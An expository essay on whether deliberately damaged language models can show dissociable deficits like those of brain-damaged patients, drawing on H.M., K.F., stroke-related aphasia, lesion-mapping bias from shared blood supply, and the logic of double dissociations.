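# Can damaged language models show dissociable cognitive deficits like those of brain-damaged patients?

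## What is a dissociable deficit, and what would count as one in a language model?

Cognitive neuropsychology uses the effects of brain damage to work out how the undamaged mind is organized. Its best evidence comes from people who have lost one ability and kept another. Since 2025, researchers have tried the same method on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They disable part of a trained model, give it a range of tests, and look for abilities that are lost while others remain. Whether clinicians' terms for patients apply to these results depends on what the terms mean, and much of their meaning comes from a small number of patients.

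### H.M. and K.F.

The most famous of these people is Henry Molaison, known in research papers as H.M. He had severe epilepsy, and in 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. The seizures eased, but H.M. forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him nineteen months later, he gave the date as March 1953 and denied having spoken to anyone just before he came into the room, though he had. In *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957), Scoville and Milner reported that his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but his "memory quotient" was 67. They found nothing wrong with his perception or reasoning.

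H.M. retained one kind of memory. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) reports that he could repeat back six or seven digits, which is an ordinary score. He could even hold a three-digit number in mind for fifteen minutes by rehearsing it continuously. Once his attention shifted, he forgot both the number and the whole episode.

K.F., described in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969), had the opposite problem. He was 28 and had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He could reliably repeat one spoken digit, but he often made mistakes with two, and with four he got one string in twenty right. Yet he learned a list of ten words in seven trials, while healthy people took nine on average, and he still remembered seven of the words two months later.

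Both men happened to take the same learning test, in which the examiner reads out pairs of words, then later gives one word from each pair and asks for the other.

| Patient | Repeating digits at once | Learning pairs of words |
|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Six or seven digits (normal) | Zero on the hard pairs, no improvement with practice |
| K.F. | One digit reliably, two at best | 14.5 points, against 15.7 for healthy people in their twenties |

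### Deficits and dissociations

A deficit is an ability that has fallen below the person's earlier level, or below the range of healthy people. A low test score doesn't establish a deficit, because people fail tests for many reasons. K.F. might have misheard the digits or had trouble saying them. Warrington and Shallice spent most of their paper testing such possibilities. They read him lists of numbers and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He caught all twenty targets with a single false alarm, so he was hearing the numbers properly. They also let him point to printed digits instead of speaking, and overall he did no better, so speech was not the problem. His difficulty was in holding several items in mind at once, mainly when he heard them rather than read them. He repeated 17 of 20 pairs of printed letters, but only 7 of 20 spoken pairs.

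In a single dissociation, damage impairs ability A but leaves ability B intact or much less impaired. H.M.'s case, taken alone, is an example. But A may just be harder than B. Perhaps learning unrelated word pairs demands more of the brain than repeating six digits, so any large enough injury would impair word-pair learning first. K.F.'s results make that explanation very hard to defend, because he passed the supposedly harder test and failed the supposedly easier one.

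Together, the two men show a double dissociation, in which one case of damage impairs A more than B and another impairs B more than A. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, and Warrington and Shallice used it when they compared K.F. with amnesic patients.

The words "more than" are there because patients seldom have one impaired ability and all others intact. K.F. spelled at the level of a six-year-old and had a verbal IQ of 79 and a non-verbal IQ of 113. *A cognitive nose?*, a review of short-term memory for smells, cites recent work in which amnesic patients with damage to the same region as H.M.'s also had some short-term impairment, though a milder one.

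A newer set of patients better shows how far real cases can depart from a clean double dissociation. In *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) tested nine people with deficits like K.F.'s and one, HS, with the reverse pattern. HS, who had just had a stroke, could name only 10 of 20 pictures, while the other nine named at least 18. But HS repeated 39 of 60 lists of digits correctly, while the nine averaged 24. Healthy people managed 55, so HS's repetition was also impaired, though less severely, and two of the nine fell one picture short of the normal range for naming. HS would not qualify under a strict definition, which requires one ability to be damaged and the other perfect. Under the comparative definition, the ten patients together do make a double dissociation, though one of the nine repeated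 35 lists, which is not reliably worse than HS's score.

### What neuropsychologists infer from such cases

Neuropsychologists have always studied the deficits of brain-damaged patients to learn how the intact system works. Caramazza and Coltheart, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, trace this practice to nineteenth-century neurologists such as Carl Wernicke and Ludwig Lichtheim, who drew box-and-arrow diagrams to explain the different ways language broke down.

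K.F. shows how a single patient can be evidence against a theory. According to the leading account of memory in the late 1960s, the "modal model", information passed through a short-term store on its way into long-term memory, and the same store served as the mind's general workspace. If so, K.F., whose short-term store could barely hold two digits, should have learned very little and found ordinary thinking difficult, but patients like him had neither problem. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, describes how this led him and Graham Hitch to replace the single store with several components, one of them a small store for speech sounds.

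Psychologists still argue over how far such inferences can go, and whether a double dissociation proves that a system has separate parts is a separate question. The argument already involves damaged computer models. Steve Majerus, Nelson Cowan and Klaus Oberauer, who think of short-term memory as an active portion of long-term memory, objected to the conclusions drawn from HS and the other nine. Among other things, they cited a 1996 simulation in which researchers damaged a small model of word repetition and got errors like those of a real patient. Bormann (2026), in *Both dissociations need to be considered*, replied that the simulation had reproduced only one half of the double dissociation, and that nobody had shown it could produce a pattern like HS's. It is fair to ask for the same evidence from much larger models.

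### Language without reasoning, reasoning without language

Researchers studying language models contrast language with reasoning more often than they test memory. They compare the models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical. A person with Wernicke's aphasia speaks fluently but says little that is meaningful, and has great difficulty understanding others.

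Some people with serious aphasia reason well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports on two tasks that need no speech. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, patients are told only whether each sort is "right" or "wrong", and must work out the sorting rule, then the next one when it changes. In Picture Arrangement, they put shuffled pictures into an order that tells a story. Many patients with Broca's aphasia did well on both tasks, except those who also had more severe trouble with comprehension. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia, or with a related type that also damages comprehension, worked out at most one of the six card-sorting rules. One person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70% on Picture Arrangement, which still counted as a moderate impairment.

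In these patients, grammar dissociated from reasoning but the understanding of meaning mostly did not, so "language" is too coarse a label for what was lost and kept. The result is only half of a double dissociation. The other half would need people who speak and understand normally but fail the card and picture tests.

### What a language model consists of

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design for processing sequences. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that can be several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Large models have dozens of layers, sometimes more than a hundred. The layers have essentially the same structure but different weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

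Each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward component. Attention moves information between tokens. For instance, the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", not "is", and attention can carry the fact that "keys" is plural to where the model must produce the verb. The feed-forward component then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large table of weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second table to produce a vector of the original length. The numbers in the middle are the model's "neurons", and a large model has thousands in every layer.

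Neither component overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there. If *x* is the vector for one token, a layer computes, leaving aside some rescaling:

*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x* and the vectors of earlier tokens)

*x*″ = *x*′ + feed-forward(*x*′)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so if someone deletes a component of a transformer, that component's own contribution disappears, but whatever the earlier layers wrote still reaches the later ones. In a chain where each step depends on the one before, a single failure would stop everything after it.

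Training starts from random weights. An algorithm goes through an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It minimises the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). The model is not taught grammar, arithmetic or geography separately. Developers later train it to follow instructions and solve problems, which mostly adjusts the same weights.

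Some models use a mixture of experts, in which each of many layers contains many parallel feed-forward blocks called "experts". A router sends each token to a few experts, so most do nothing for any given token.

People change trained models in several ways, usually for reasons unrelated to neuropsychology. Pruning deletes weights, units or whole layers to make a model smaller. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, which adds small errors throughout. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new data. Ablation, mostly a research tool, switches off a component by replacing its output or weights with zero, an average or a value from another input. When researchers deliberately and permanently disable chosen weights or units, they often call it a lesion, as in medicine.

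### What a "yes" could mean

Suppose an intact model answers 90% of grammar questions and 80% of arithmetic questions correctly. One lesion lowers its grammar score to 60% and its arithmetic score to 78%. A different lesion, made in a fresh copy, lowers grammar to 88% and arithmetic to 30%. That would be a double dissociation by the definition used for H.M. and K.F. It would be better evidence than the patients provided in one respect, because each damaged copy can be compared with the intact model, whereas Warrington and Shallice had to compare K.F. with other people.

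In another respect, models are harder to test than patients. An examiner can use cards and pictures with a patient who no longer understands speech, but a text-only model has to read an arithmetic problem and write the answer. A lesion that damages reading could therefore look like a loss of arithmetic. To test models, researchers need some equivalent of the tapping and pointing tests that Warrington and Shallice gave K.F.

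Even with good tests, people who say that damaged language models show deficits like those of patients could be making any of three claims:

- **(a)** Damage to a model can impair one ability and spare another.
- **(b)** The impaired abilities match recognised human faculties, such as short-term memory or grammar.
- **(c)** The deficits combine into the syndromes seen in patients, a syndrome being a set of symptoms that tend to occur together.

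Claim (a) could be true without the other two. A lesion might abolish a model's ability to close brackets in computer code and leave its other abilities intact. That would be a dissociation, although it matches no deficit that clinicians have named. Claim (b) requires that the abilities a model can lose separately match the ones that people can. Claim (c) is stronger still, and clinicians are not always sure what belongs to a syndrome. K.F. understood speech well but repeated it badly, which is the usual picture in conduction aphasia, but Warrington and Shallice could not decide whether he had an unusually pure form of it or something else. Some human symptoms may also occur together only because one artery supplies neighbouring regions of the brain. Evidence for (a) is not evidence for (c), so each experiment on a damaged model needs to be weighed against all three claims.

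There is good reason to doubt even (a). A transformer is a stack of near-identical layers that all write to one shared stream and are trained, at least at first, on one objective. Engineers did not assign grammar or arithmetic to particular parts of it, and it is not obvious where a faculty could be lost. One might expect damage to make the model somewhat worse at everything.

A language model's layers share the same design, but training gives each one different weights, so they could still specialize. If damage simply made the model worse at everything, it would still produce many single dissociations, because the model would fail hard tasks while still passing easy ones. But different lesions should then remove abilities in roughly the same order, and they should not produce a pair like H.M. and K.F., each of whom failed at what the other could do.

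## How do blood supply, anatomy and development shape patients' deficits?

A surgeon chose the site of H.M.'s brain damage, and a motorcycle accident caused K.F.'s. But stroke is the most common cause of aphasia, so much of what neurologists know about language loss comes from stroke patients, and strokes do not damage the brain at random.

In an ischaemic stroke, the most common kind, an artery is blocked and the tissue beyond the blockage begins to die within minutes. The region an artery supplies is called its vascular territory. Neighbouring areas in the same territory tend to die together even if they have different functions, so a patient can lose two unrelated abilities at once.

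The middle cerebral artery, which spreads over the side of the brain, is the most important artery for language. According to *Relationship Between Brain Lesions in Patients with Post-Stroke Aphasia and Their Performance*, more than 80% of the lesions that cause aphasia after a stroke lie in tissue that this artery supplies. The two best-known types of aphasia match its two main divisions, and O'Sullivan, Brownsett and Copland (2019), in *Language and language disorders*, describe the usual result of a blockage in each. The superior division supplies the lower outer part of the frontal lobe, including Broca's area, and a stroke there typically leaves speech halting and ungrammatical. The inferior division supplies the side of the temporal lobe, including Wernicke's area, and a stroke there typically leaves speech fluent but empty.

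The superior division also supplies areas that control movement, so people with Broca's aphasia often have a weak right arm. Grammar and arm strength clearly don't depend on the same faculty, so it is easy to see that they are impaired together because of a shared blood supply. Such a coincidence is much harder to spot when both lost abilities are mental.

### Tracing a deficit to the wrong place

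Researchers often use lesion mapping to find out which part of the brain an ability depends on. They scan many patients, divide the brain image into small cubes called voxels, and test for each voxel whether patients with damage there have the deficit more often than patients without it. The method assumes that damage to one voxel is independent of damage to the others. This assumption is false because voxels supplied by the same artery tend to be damaged together.

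When one artery feeds two brain areas, researchers can attribute an ability to the wrong one. Suppose an ability depends on area A, and damage to any third of A abolishes it. Thirty stroke patients have lost the ability, ten through damage to each third. The artery that feeds A also feeds a nearby area, B, which the ability doesn't depend on, and all thirty strokes have destroyed B. Patients who kept the ability have both areas intact. A researcher who tests one voxel at a time will find damage to any given voxel of A in ten of the thirty patients, and damage to B in all thirty. B will seem to be the area responsible for the ability, and studying another thirty such patients would make the researcher more confident in this mistake.

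Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error is. Nobody knows for certain where the abilities lost in real deficits are located, so they simulated deficits in patients with real strokes. They took scans of 581 acute stroke patients at University College London Hospitals and aligned the brains to one template, mirroring some so that every lesion was on the same side. Then they picked a single voxel, 2 mm across, and supposed that some ability depended on it alone. Any patient whose stroke covered that voxel counted as having the deficit. They ran the usual voxel-by-voxel analysis, found the centre of the region it identified, and measured how far this was from the true voxel.

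They repeated the exercise for all 90,469 voxels that at least four strokes had damaged. The average error was 15.7 mm, with a standard deviation of 9.15 mm, enough to place an ability in the wrong lobe. The errors also had a consistent direction. Locations on the surface of the brain shifted inwards to the deep white matter, and locations in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted towards the path of the middle cerebral artery. If the surrounding damage had been random, the errors would have pointed in all directions and cancelled out. Because they didn't, repeating the study with more patients will produce the same errors.

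It is unrealistic to assume that an ability depends on a single voxel, so Mah and colleagues also ran the simulation with Brodmann areas, the numbered regions of a standard map of the cortex. A simulated patient now had a 90% chance of a deficit if the stroke had destroyed at least a fifth of the chosen area. The average error was almost the same, 15.9 mm, but varied more between areas.

Mah and colleagues ran a simulation that bears on a dispute about visuospatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of the space around them. Some evidence linked neglect to Brodmann area 44, in the frontal lobe, and area 39, in the parietal lobe, but an earlier study of patients had traced it to the superior temporal gyrus, in the temporal lobe. When Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit caused by damage to area 39 or area 44, the standard analysis placed it in the superior temporal gyrus. The earlier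 study could therefore have got its result even if the superior temporal gyrus had no part in neglect, though Mah and colleagues did not conclude that neglect depends on areas 39 and 44.

### The dispute over the remedy

Mah and colleagues proposed a multivariate method, which analyses all the voxels together. They used a support vector machine, a program that learns to sort cases into two groups. It received each patient's 90,469 voxels, marked as damaged or intact, and learned to predict who had the deficit. In the simulation with areas 39 and 44, it detected about 80% of the deficits in patients it had not been trained on, and correctly identified about 97% of the patients without one. The voxels it relied on most were in the two correct areas.

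Hans-Otto Karnath and David Smith responded with a commentary whose title called multivariate analysis "the next step". Parashkev Nachev, one of Mah's co-authors, replied in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (2014) that it had to come first. He took their commentary to mean that the method is useful mainly when an ability depends on several areas at once. He argued that researchers need it even when an ability depends on a single area, because the problem comes from the shape of strokes, however simple the brain's organisation. The large errors for single voxels support his argument.

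Karnath and Smith also favoured dividing the brain into large regions and analysing those together. Nachev objected that the bias would then operate inside each region, where no analysis could detect it. He also rejected correcting for the total size of each lesion. Strokes that reach the surface of the brain tend to be larger than deep ones, so the correction would bias the results against surface areas.

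The need for something like the multivariate remedy is clearer than whether it works. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), including Nachev, reused the same 581 scans in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*. They divided the brain into 41 Brodmann areas and simulated all-or-nothing deficits that each depended on one area. A standard area-by-area test classified only 48% of the areas correctly, and correcting for lesion size raised this to 71%. Two multivariate methods classified all of them correctly. But when a deficit depended on both area 39 and area 44, and grew gradually with the amount of damage, the multivariate methods classified only 26% and 33% of areas correctly, compared with 22% and 29% for the standard methods. The multivariate methods did give the wrong areas much less weight.

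These simulations also assumed that abilities depend on exactly the 41 areas used in the analysis, so they could not reveal the errors inside large regions that Nachev warned about. Zavaglia and colleagues cite a comparison of thirteen methods, on simulated and real data, that found no clear advantage for the multivariate ones.

If two brain areas are always damaged together, lesion mapping can never tell their functions apart, whatever statistical method is used (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023, *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*).

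### Lesions in the shape of arteries

Zhao, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2020), in *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour*, studied 70 people who still had aphasia at least a year after a left-hemisphere stroke. They used principal component analysis to find groups of voxels that tended to be damaged in the same patients. Although the analysis used no information about blood vessels, most of the twenty components it produced resembled the territories of the middle cerebral artery's branches, as drawn in studies from the 1970s. Two lay along the borders between that artery's territory and those of neighbouring arteries, and four were too scattered to interpret.

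Zhao and colleagues matched the components to the old drawings by eye, and a different rule for choosing the number of components gave 32, many of them small and hard to interpret. A larger study makes the resemblance more convincing. Halai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the vascular territories in left hemisphere stroke*, grouped the lesions of 526 patients and found four large clusters, which corresponded to the anterior cerebral artery, the two divisions of the middle cerebral artery, and the posterior cerebral artery. The 28 smaller clusters within them were only moderately stable. When the researchers split the patients into random halves, the clusters from the two halves had an average overlap of 0.5 out of a possible 1. Halai and colleagues asked whether such clusters set the "effective" resolution of stroke research, however sharp the scans are.

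Zhao and colleagues also repeated Mah's simulation on their own 70 patients. The average error was 16.3 mm for single voxels, close to the original figure. It was 22.5 mm for Brodmann areas and 13.9 mm for the artery-like components. The bias therefore doesn't depend on one hospital's patients. None of the methods they tried to correct it, multivariate or otherwise, was clearly the best.

The same patients' scores on 21 tests of language and thinking varied along four main dimensions: phonology (the handling of speech sounds), which affected repetition, naming and digit span; semantics (the understanding of meaning); problem-solving; and the fluency of speech. But no dimension corresponded neatly to one branch of the artery. Fluency, for example, was related to damage in two components, one in the frontal cortex and one deep in the brain, which together explained about 24% of the differences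 in fluency between patients. For the other dimensions, the figure ranged from 21% to 32%. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it suggests that arteries explain the shape of patients' lesions much better than the pattern of their deficits.

### Are the aphasia syndromes vascular?

O'Sullivan and colleagues write that in ischaemic stroke, the clustering of symptoms into the classical syndromes is "mostly a function of underlying vascular anatomy".

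Broca's aphasia offers some good evidence that blood supply shapes patients' deficits. *Aphasia and aphasia recovery* (Wilson and Fridriksson, 2019) describes a 1976 finding by the neurologist J. P. Mohr that damage confined to Broca's area does not cause lasting Broca's aphasia, which requires a much larger lesion. So the syndrome seems to need damage to several neighbouring areas as well, which a blockage in a large branch of an artery tends to cause.

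The philosophical paper *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* takes the opposite view. It uses the two aphasias as examples of natural kinds, categories that exist whether or not anyone has named them and that let scientists predict features of new cases from old ones. On this account, halting speech, poor grammar and good comprehension go together because patients with these symptoms share damage to Broca's area and the tissue beneath it. Mohr's finding is a problem for the simplest version of that explanation. A more general problem is that a shared artery would also be a real common cause and would also support predictions about the next patient, so Broca's aphasia could be a natural kind of stroke without being a natural kind of mental breakdown.

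Aphasia subtypes may not be very good categories even for stroke patients. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that most patients do not fit neatly into any subtype. Clinicians often assign the labels with a test called the Western Aphasia Battery. *Topological inference on brain networks across subtypes of post-stroke aphasia* explains that the test's cut-offs divide patients into two groups on each of fluency, comprehension and repetition, which makes eight subtypes. A patient needs a fluency score of at least 5 to count as fluent. *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* describes two Danish patients, ML and MK, who received different diagnoses mainly because of a two-point difference in fluency.

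| Score | ML (Broca's aphasia) | MK (Wernicke's aphasia) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Comprehension | 144 of 200 | 134 of 200 |
| Repetition | 56 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Naming | 83 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

MK did slightly better than ML on one part of the comprehension test, in which patients had to follow a series of spoken commands, although poor comprehension is supposed to be typical of Wernicke's aphasia.

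Wilson and Fridriksson add that many patients get a different label if they take a different test battery, and that people with the same label can differ considerably. They describe an alternative in which each patient is a point in a space of symptoms, and a syndrome is a region of that space where many patients happen to lie. In one study they cite, four underlying factors explained 79% of the variation in 27 features of patients' speech. The review *Naturalistic language assessment and brain-network biomarkers in post-stroke aphasia for precision neurorehabilitation* also uses graded profiles instead of discrete syndromes.

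Ingram, Halai and colleagues (2020), in *Graded, multidimensional intra- and intergroup variations in primary progressive aphasia*, found similar graded dimensions of phonology, semantics and fluency in aphasia after stroke and in primary progressive aphasia, in which a degenerative disease slowly destroys language areas. A summary from their institute, MRC CBU's *A data driven assessment of diagnoses of aphasia* (2021), lists the full set as phonology, semantics, speech production and cognition. Since degeneration doesn't follow the branches of the middle cerebral artery, these dimensions probably reflect how language works rather than the layout of arteries, while the sharply bounded syndromes result more from blood supply and the cut-offs in clinicians' tests.

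### Semantic dementia

Semantic dementia, also called the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, shows how much patients' deficits depend on the cause of the damage. In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who were gradually losing their knowledge of what objects are. They also had great trouble finding and understanding words, but their grammar, handling of speech sounds and general thinking remained good.

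Nearly all such patients also have surface dyslexia, in which they lose knowledge of particular words and can read aloud only by the rules of spelling. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' examples, a person with surface dyslexia can pronounce the invented word "yatchet" but has trouble with the irregular word "bough".

This is quite different from Wernicke's aphasia, which also impairs comprehension but disrupts the sounds of speech as well. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia choose wrong words and wrong sounds, and may produce words that don't exist. Someone who had seen only stroke patients might well have supposed that meaning and speech sounds depend on the same system, or on two systems too close together for a stroke to damage only one.

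The damage in semantic dementia is centred on the front of the temporal lobe, which strokes seldom reach. Zhao and colleagues cite a map of strokes in the middle cerebral artery in which the chance of damage is over 30% in part of the frontal lobe and the neighbouring insula, but below 5% in the lower part of the temporal lobe. Wilson and Fridriksson conclude that because of this anatomy, researchers were largely unaware of how much the front of the temporal lobe matters for word knowledge until they studied semantic dementia systematically in the 1990s. By then they had been studying aphasia in stroke patients for more than a century.

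Degenerative diseases also damage the brain selectively. Each variant of primary progressive aphasia, for example, has its own typical pattern of shrinkage. Moore and colleagues note that brain tumours appear more often in some frontal and temporal areas than elsewhere, and that head injuries also affect some areas more than others. Every disease damages the brain unevenly, but the pattern differs between diseases. So if two symptoms occur together after strokes but separately in degenerative disease, the strokes probably cause both because the same artery supplies the areas involved.

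### Lost together and lost apart

A thought experiment in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* (Xu, Jha and Nachev, 2018) clarifies the role of arteries. Xu and colleagues first imagine a disease that destroys single voxels at random, with every voxel equally likely to be destroyed. With enough patients, researchers could map an ability that depends on one small area as precisely as they liked. Abilities that depend on several areas would take more patients, but the map would still be roughly right. Xu and colleagues then imagine the reverse, a brain in which each ability depends on a single voxel but the damage comes from ordinary strokes. The standard method would map this brain incorrectly, even though its organisation could not be simpler.

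In a population with the first disease, grammar and arm strength would no longer fail together, and many of the classical syndromes would probably disappear. Meaning and speech sounds could still be impaired separately, because that depends on whether the brain handles them with different tissue. Arteries determine which abilities a stroke impairs together, so they can hide a possible dissociation, as they did with the front of the temporal lobe. Which abilities can be lost separately depends instead on functional specialisation, the condition in which some parts matter much more for one kind of task than for others.

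Symptoms can also go together for functional reasons. K.F. had poor short-term memory for speech and trouble repeating sentences, plausibly because repeating a sentence requires remembering it. It can be hard to tell whether an association between two deficits is functional or anatomical. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, patients with aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke worked out an average of 2.6 of the six card-sorting rules, compared with 4.4 for patients who had had a left-hemisphere stroke but no aphasia. Correcting for lesion size did not change the result. People may use language to reason about the cards, or the strokes that caused aphasia may also have damaged nearby tissue needed for reasoning, which a correction for size would not reveal.

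People with severe aphasia can often still calculate, reason logically and work out what other people are thinking. In *Acquired Language Disorders*, Wilson (2025) attributes other aphasia patients' deficits in these abilities to damage that hits several brain networks at once. A few patients with severe aphasia who reason well are better evidence on whether reasoning depends on language than many who do badly at both.

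If a damaged language model never showed Broca's aphasia as clinicians know it, the reason might only be that it has no artery like the one that makes the symptoms occur together in patients. The model could still lose grammar and meaning separately.

### Damage early in life

The argument so far has left out that brains change after damage, even in adults. Most people with aphasia improve in the weeks and months after a stroke, and Wilson and Fridriksson report that most of the spontaneous recovery comes within the first three months. A patient's deficits therefore depend partly on when the patient is tested. Bormann and colleagues saw HS just after a stroke, while K.F. was tested eleven years after an accident, so K.F.'s brain had far longer to adapt.

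In most adults, though, the right hemisphere doesn't take over language from a damaged left one to any great extent. Paul Broca suggested in 1865 that it might learn to, much as a child learns language the first time. But according to Wilson, recovery seems to take place largely in the language areas that survive, and language continues to depend strongly on the left hemisphere, although the corresponding areas on the right may help.

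Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. Children who lose the left hemisphere early enough can still learn to speak using the right, whereas an adult who lost the same tissue would probably have severe and lasting aphasia. The left hemisphere does support language in adults, but other tissue could have taken on that role if the damage had come earlier. This suggests that specialisation arises at least partly during development.

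The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith built a broader argument on this idea. She argued that specialised parts of the mind emerge fairly late, through a long interaction between genes, brain, behaviour and environment, so an early problem should affect many abilities. She therefore objected when some researchers explained autism as the failure of a "theory of mind" module, which works out what other people think, and when others explained certain children's language problems as the absence of an inborn language module. In her view, these explanations wrongly assumed that one part of a child's mind can be missing while the rest develops normally. She and Michael Thomas called this assumption "residual normality".

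Her main example was Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues found much more widespread impairments than researchers first described. The early descriptions combined a low IQ with a normal ability to process social cues, which looks like a clean dissociation. Studies of autistic children have similarly found difficulties with perceiving motion, searching a visual scene and doing several tasks at once, none of which obviously requires a theory of mind.

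A defender of modules could reply that one early failure may have many later consequences. For example, a child who can't tell what other people are thinking will presumably learn less from them, about language and much else. But a defender who says this accepts most of Karmiloff-Smith's point, since the child's other abilities would then not have developed normally.

Her argument allows for developmental dissociations in the comparative sense, since a child with Williams syndrome may still be much worse at some things than at others. But it undermines using that uneven profile to map the normal mind. Even a normal score may be misleading, because a child who has grown up with the disorder might reach the right answers by an unusual route. By contrast, H.M. was 27 when Scoville operated, so whatever he could still do afterwards, he had learned with an intact hippocampus.

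## Does a double dissociation prove that a system has separate parts?

Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the double dissociation, called it "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a brain area is specialised for one function. Few psychologists would now put it so strongly. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that this doesn't logically follow, and researchers have since built artificial neural networks that show double dissociations without a separate part for each ability. These networks were tiny, but they learned by adjusting weights to reduce errors, as language models do, so the argument about them also applies to damaged language models.

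### What the inference assumes

The usual explanation of H.M. and K.F. is that learning new facts and holding speech in mind depend on at least partly separate components, and that each man had damage to a different one. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, draws mainly on Alfonso Caramazza, Max Coltheart and Tim Shallice to set out what neuropsychologists must assume to reason this way.

Researchers who infer separate components from a double dissociation assume **modularity**, meaning that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. Damage must also be able to affect one component without the other. If two components occupied the same tissue, no injury would separate them, so a theory with two components could be true even if no patient ever showed a double dissociation. The lack of a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence that two abilities share a component.

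**Subtractivity** is the assumption that brain damage can remove or weaken components but can't add any. Without it, K.F.'s good word learning might have come from a system that developed after his accident and that healthy people lack. A patient who uses old components to do a task in a new way doesn't violate the assumption.

**Universality** means that all healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way. Results from H.M. and K.F. can be combined only if their minds had the same structure before they were injured. Caramazza argued in 1986 that averaging results is reasonable for healthy people but not for patients, because two patients with the same diagnosis may have quite different damage. This is why so much of the evidence comes from single cases.

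Trained models meet two of these conditions better than people do. Copies of one model are identical before anyone damages them, and a damaged model can't develop a new component unless someone trains it further. It is an open question whether the model has somewhat independent components to begin with.

### When one shared resource is enough

Shallice used the term "resource artefact" for a dissociation that arises only because one task is harder than the other. Karl Lashley's rat experiments, published in 1930, give a good example. Rats that had learned a complex maze had serious trouble with it after losing more than 15% of their cortex, whichever part was removed, but rats that had learned a simpler maze could lose up to half without effect. The simple explanation is that running the complex maze takes more cortex.

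Suppose two tasks use the same pool of 100 units of some resource. Task A needs 80 units for a perfect score and task B needs 40, and the score falls in proportion when fewer units are available. Damage that leaves 60 units lowers A to 75% but leaves B at 100%. Damage that leaves 30 units lowers A to 38% and B to 75%. No amount of damage makes B worse than A, so a patient who did well on A and badly on B would be evidence against a single pool.

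This works only because B never scores below A at any level of damage. In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice showed what can happen otherwise. Suppose that task C survives mild damage and then collapses, while task D declines steadily:

| Resource left | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 100% | 100% |
| 60 units | 95% | 60% |
| 20 units | 5% | 20% |

A patient with 60 units of the resource left is much better at C than at D, and a patient with 20 units left is better at D than at C. These two patients meet the comparative definition of a double dissociation, although both tasks depend on the same resource. But the patient with milder damage does better than the other patient on both tasks.

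Shallice solved this by comparing the patients with each other on each task. One patient must be clearly better than the other at C and clearly worse at D. A single resource can't produce this crossover if losing some of it never improves a score. Let *C*(*r*) and *D*(*r*) be the scores of someone with *r* units of the resource left. If one patient has *r*₁ units and another has fewer, *r*₂, then *C*(*r*₁) ≥ *C*(*r*₂) and *D*(*r*₁) ≥ *D*(*r*₂), so the first patient does at least as well on both tasks.

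H.M. and K.F. meet this stricter standard because H.M. could repeat more digits than K.F., who could learn more word pairs. But the proof depends on universality, since it assumes that both patients' scores would have fallen along the same curves.

### Opposite deficits in one small network

A crossover rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't prove that each task has its own part of the system. The best-known demonstration of this comes from research on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people misread a word as one with a related meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Most people with the disorder also read concrete words like "table" better than abstract words like "justice".

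*Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) built on a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Shallice published in 1991. Hinton and Shallice trained it to turn the spelling of 40 short words into their meanings. It had 28 input units for letters, 40 intermediate units, and 68 output units for features of meaning, such as having legs or being found on farms. Another 60 "clean-up" units received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back. The direct path from the letters produced a rough meaning, and the clean-up loop gradually shifted it towards the exact meaning of a word the network had learned.

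Hinton and Shallice then deleted random units or connections, or added noise to the weights. They counted an output as a response only if it was close to the meaning of one word and clearly further from all the others. With one exception, every type of lesion produced three kinds of error more often than chance would predict: visual errors ("cat" read as "cot"), semantic errors ("cat" read as "dog") and errors that were both ("cat" read as "rat").

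Patients with deep dyslexia usually make visual errors as well as semantic ones, and the older box-and-arrow theories could not explain why. One possibility was that the injuries happened to damage two neighbouring systems. In the network, a single lesion almost anywhere produced both kinds of error, so these symptoms can occur together for reasons unrelated to anatomy.

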